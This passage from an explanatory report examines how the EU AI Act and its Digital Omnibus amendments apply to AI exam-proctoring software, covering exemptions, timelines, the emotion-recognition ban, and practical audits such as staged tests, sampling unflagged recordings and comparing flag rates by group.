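The other exempt example is identity verification, because a human proctor decides whether the candidate may continue. Areeb Khan spent days trying to get past an automated check before a practice bar exam, and a system that shuts people out by itself would not match the Commission's example. If a proctor does decide, the product would be exempt from the Act's duty to look for bias, even though several candidates with dark skin reported trouble at this stage. A vendor that combines the identity check with behaviour monitoring may be unable to claim the exemption, because the draft treats connected components as one system if they jointly influence a decision.

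It is also uncertain whether the category covers licensing exams. The Commission interprets "educational and vocational training institutions" broadly enough to include adult education, but a body that examines people but does not teach them is not obviously such an institution. If it isn't, point 3(d) would not cover a European equivalent of the California bar exam.

### Products already on the market

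The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, and that one covers how companies manage quality.

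The Act will apply to products already on sale by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a type and model rather than individual sales, so a vendor could sell an unchanged product to a new university in 2029 without taking on the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. Some public universities may count as public authorities, but a private one like Bocconi probably would not.

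Proctoring software changes often, so a lot depends on which changes count as significant. Replacing a face detector with a new one trained in-house, as Respondus has done, would presumably count. If so, a vendor would have a reason to release major changes before December 2027 and to hold back a better detector after that, because releasing one would trigger the full set of duties. Candidates with dark skin could then be left with the older detector for longer.

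Even a vendor that has to comply will mostly assess itself. Among the uses in Annex III, the Omnibus provides for outside assessment bodies only for certain biometric systems. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum false positive rate. Without a standard for proctoring, a vendor might report how reliably its software detects faces, which is a poor measure of how often its flags indicate cheating.

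Two changes in the Omnibus could still help outsiders. Institutions may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. That weakens one excuse for not comparing flag rates between groups. Equality bodies can also request documents through the authority that supervises the market, which must obtain them from the vendor or institution where necessary. In a case like Robin Pocornie's, the tribunal might see the test results that VU Amsterdam could not show it.

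Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the AI Act generally leaves data protection rules, including the GDPR, intact. A product could therefore meet all of the Act's duties for high-risk systems and still be unlawful in Italy.

### Whether inferring an intention to cheat is emotion recognition

The AI Act bans the use in education of software that infers emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has no exemption for older products. If it covered proctoring software that looks for signs of cheating, institutions would have to stop using it now, instead of waiting for duties that may never apply to existing products.

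Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, a university may use eye tracking in an online exam to see where a student is looking, for example to detect forbidden notes. If the software also detects anxiety or emotional arousal, its use is prohibited.

Critics argue that inferring an intention to cheat should be covered too. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and software that treats a glance as a sign of cheating seems to infer an intention. The scientific objection is also similar. People express anxiety in different ways and look away for different reasons, so in both cases the software infers a state of mind from a movement that can have many causes.

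The Commission has the better argument on the wording. The ban mentions only emotions, although the definition elsewhere in the Act includes intentions. The legislators also listed exam monitoring as a high-risk use, which would make little sense if they had meant to forbid most of it. The critics can answer that the category would still cover plenty of other uses, such as detecting a phone or a second person in the room. But the draft guidelines of 2026 also treat software that finds "patterns that may indicate cheating" as high-risk rather than banned.

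The distinction may do little to help a nervous candidate. The law bans software that labels the candidate "anxious" but permits software that flags the same restless eye movements as "looking away", so a vendor can comply by removing the emotion label and keeping the measurement.

### What would have revealed each failure in time

The AI Act's high-risk duties did not apply to any of the failures in the next table, most of which happened in the United States. The second column therefore describes what these or similar duties would have revealed if they had been in force.

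| Failure | Would a legal duty have revealed it before harm? | Practical measure that could have |
|---|---|---|
| A third of California's candidates flagged | Perhaps. A stated accuracy figure would help only if it included false positives at the settings used | Trial with honest volunteers, and a halt when the flag rate is implausible |
| Unequal face detection at Louisville | Probably, if the vendor tested for bias with realistic webcam video. Equality law usually waits for a complaint | Trial with different skin tones in the same light, then flag rates by group |
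| Missed cheats at Twente | Partly. The vendor must test accuracy, but no rule requires a minimum sensitivity | Trial with known cheats, and random review of unflagged recordings |
| Thin review at Iowa | Unlikely. A duty to appoint trained reviewers does not show whether they watch | Review logs, and test recordings mixed in with real ones |
| Notices that California candidates could hardly answer | No. Rights to an explanation or a hearing mostly begin after the accusation | A second person checks each notice before it goes out |

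Several practical measures are more promising than the legal duties because they test the software as the institution uses it. A vendor's figures come from tests with its own settings, cameras and volunteers.

### Staged tests with known cheats

A staged test would repeat the Twente design with more volunteers, each taking a mock exam at home on their own computer. Measuring sensitivity takes about 90 volunteers told to cheat, as noted earlier, and measuring a false positive rate of around 10 percent to within three points takes about 385 honest ones. Paying each of these 475 people $60 for three hours would cost $28,500, or 3.4 percent of the $830,000 California paid ExamSoft to proctor its October 2020 exam. Staff time would add to that cost.

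A much smaller test would have been enough to reveal California's problem. If the software wrongly flags 35 percent of honest candidates, it has less than a one in 1,000 chance of flagging fewer than 20 out of 100 honest volunteers. A large gap between two groups' false positive rates also takes fewer people to detect. With about 60 honest volunteers in each group, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 30 percent.

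The best objection to using a mock exam is that volunteers told to cheat differ from people who cheat to pass. The volunteers have nothing to lose, and real cheats will invent methods that the organisers didn't think of. The measured sensitivity may therefore be too high or too low. The objection is weaker for false positives, because honest volunteers need only do what honest candidates do. The main difference is stress, which probably makes people fidget more, so a calm mock exam would tend to underestimate the false positive rate. An institution that finds too many false flags in a calm trial has little reason to expect fewer in the real exam.

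Universities could also fairly say they had no time for this in March 2020. That excuse had weakened by October, and it no longer applies to a contract that comes up for renewal.

### Random review of unflagged recordings

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged recordings is the only one of these measures that estimates how much cheating the software missed in the real exam. In California, the software did not flag 5,730 online candidates. If reviewers had watched 300 of their recordings, chosen at random, and found no cheating, they could have been 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the 5,730, or roughly 57 people, had visibly cheated.

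Reviewing these recordings takes a long time because nobody has marked the moments to watch. Candidates had to stay in view for 9.5 hours, so 300 recordings would take 2,850 hours to watch at normal speed and about 1,400 at double speed. The same number of recordings of a one-hour university exam would take about a tenth as long. Reviewers could save time by watching a randomly chosen half hour of each recording, but they could easily miss a short act of cheating.

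The sample also misses any cheating that the reviewers fail to notice. If they notice only one cheat in six, as at Twente, finding three among 300 recordings would mean there were about 18. The sample's figure is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. A stranger would watch hundreds of people in their bedrooms with no reason to suspect them, and a European regulator might ask whether this is necessary. Asking for volunteers would not solve the problem, because cheats would decline. An institution could limit the intrusion by using the sample only for statistics unless the reviewer sees clear proof of cheating, but it would have to tell candidates about that exception in advance. Whether the knowledge gained is worth the intrusion depends partly on how many people the software affects, so the case is much stronger for a national licensing exam than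 for a class of 40.

### Flag and clearance rates by group

Once an institution has linked its records, it takes little work to publish how many people in each group the software flagged and how many of those the reviewers cleared. One term's figures could have protected the next term's students from a faulty detector, though not the first students who took an exam with it.

An institution needs to publish both flag rates and clearance rates. In the earlier example of two invented groups, the software flags 11 percent of one group and about 31 percent of the other. If reviewers make no mistakes, they clear 89 percent of the flagged people in the first group and 96 percent in the second. A report that gave only clearance rates would make the groups look nearly alike, although honest people in the second group are three times as likely to be flagged.

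The main argument against publishing such figures is that they can't explain a gap. The cause could be the detector, the lighting, slow connections or a real difference in cheating. Readers might take a high flag rate as evidence that a group cheats more, which would further harm people the software already treats badly. The institution would have to publish the clearance rate beside the flag rate and investigate the cause. A table could also identify someone in a small group, such as the only flagged candidate with a rare disability. Combining results from several terms or leaving out small groups would protect these candidates, but it would also hide the errors that are hardest to find in any other way.

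### A halt when the flag rate is implausible

Before an exam, an institution can work out how many flags it should expect:

expected flag rate = (sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose an exam body believes that at most 10 percent of candidates cheat, that the software catches 60 percent of them, and that a false positive rate of 5 percent is tolerable. It should expect to flag no more than 10.5 percent of candidates, or 21 of the first 200 recordings. At California's rate, the software would have flagged about 70. Staff could have stopped there and looked for a cause, such as the Lenovo microphones, before anyone sent a notice. Pausing accusations would not stop the exam and would mainly delay some results.

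Whether a flag rate is implausible depends on how common one believes cheating is. Someone who accepted the survey finding that 54.7 percent of students cheated online during the pandemic would calculate an expected flag rate of 35 percent, almost exactly California's actual rate. A strict ceiling on flags could hinder action against real cheating when an exam leaks and a third of the candidates cheat.

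Checking a small sample can usually distinguish between these explanations. If more than half of the candidates had cheated, about 47 of every 50 flags would have been correct. When California's staff reviewed the recordings, they thought only about seven of every 50 flags warranted a notice. Cheating that the recordings didn't show could explain part of the difference, but an institution that can't see cheating in a recording has no good basis for an accusation. The halt therefore works best as an instruction to check 50 flags before acting on 3,000.

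### Testing the reviewers and the notices

Iowa's auditors counted how many alerts instructors had opened and found that little review was taking place. Counting is easy, but it doesn't show whether the people who opened the alerts made good decisions. Mixing test recordings with real ones would show this, as Duolingo's faked alerts did for its own proctors. An institution that had already run a staged test could reuse those recordings, since it would know which volunteers had cheated. Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, and someone might recognise a volunteer. But using volunteers' recordings avoids attaching a false alert to a real candidate, who could suffer if staff forgot to remove it.

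Notices are the easiest part of the process to improve. Before a notice goes out, a colleague who has not seen the case could check whether it gives the time, the behaviour and the rule, and whether an innocent person could answer it. At ten minutes each, checking California's 432 notices would have taken 72 hours. A specific notice will sometimes help a cheat prepare an excuse to fit the evidence, but cheats already know what they did. An innocent candidate can't begin to explain a glance from six weeks ago without knowing when it happened.
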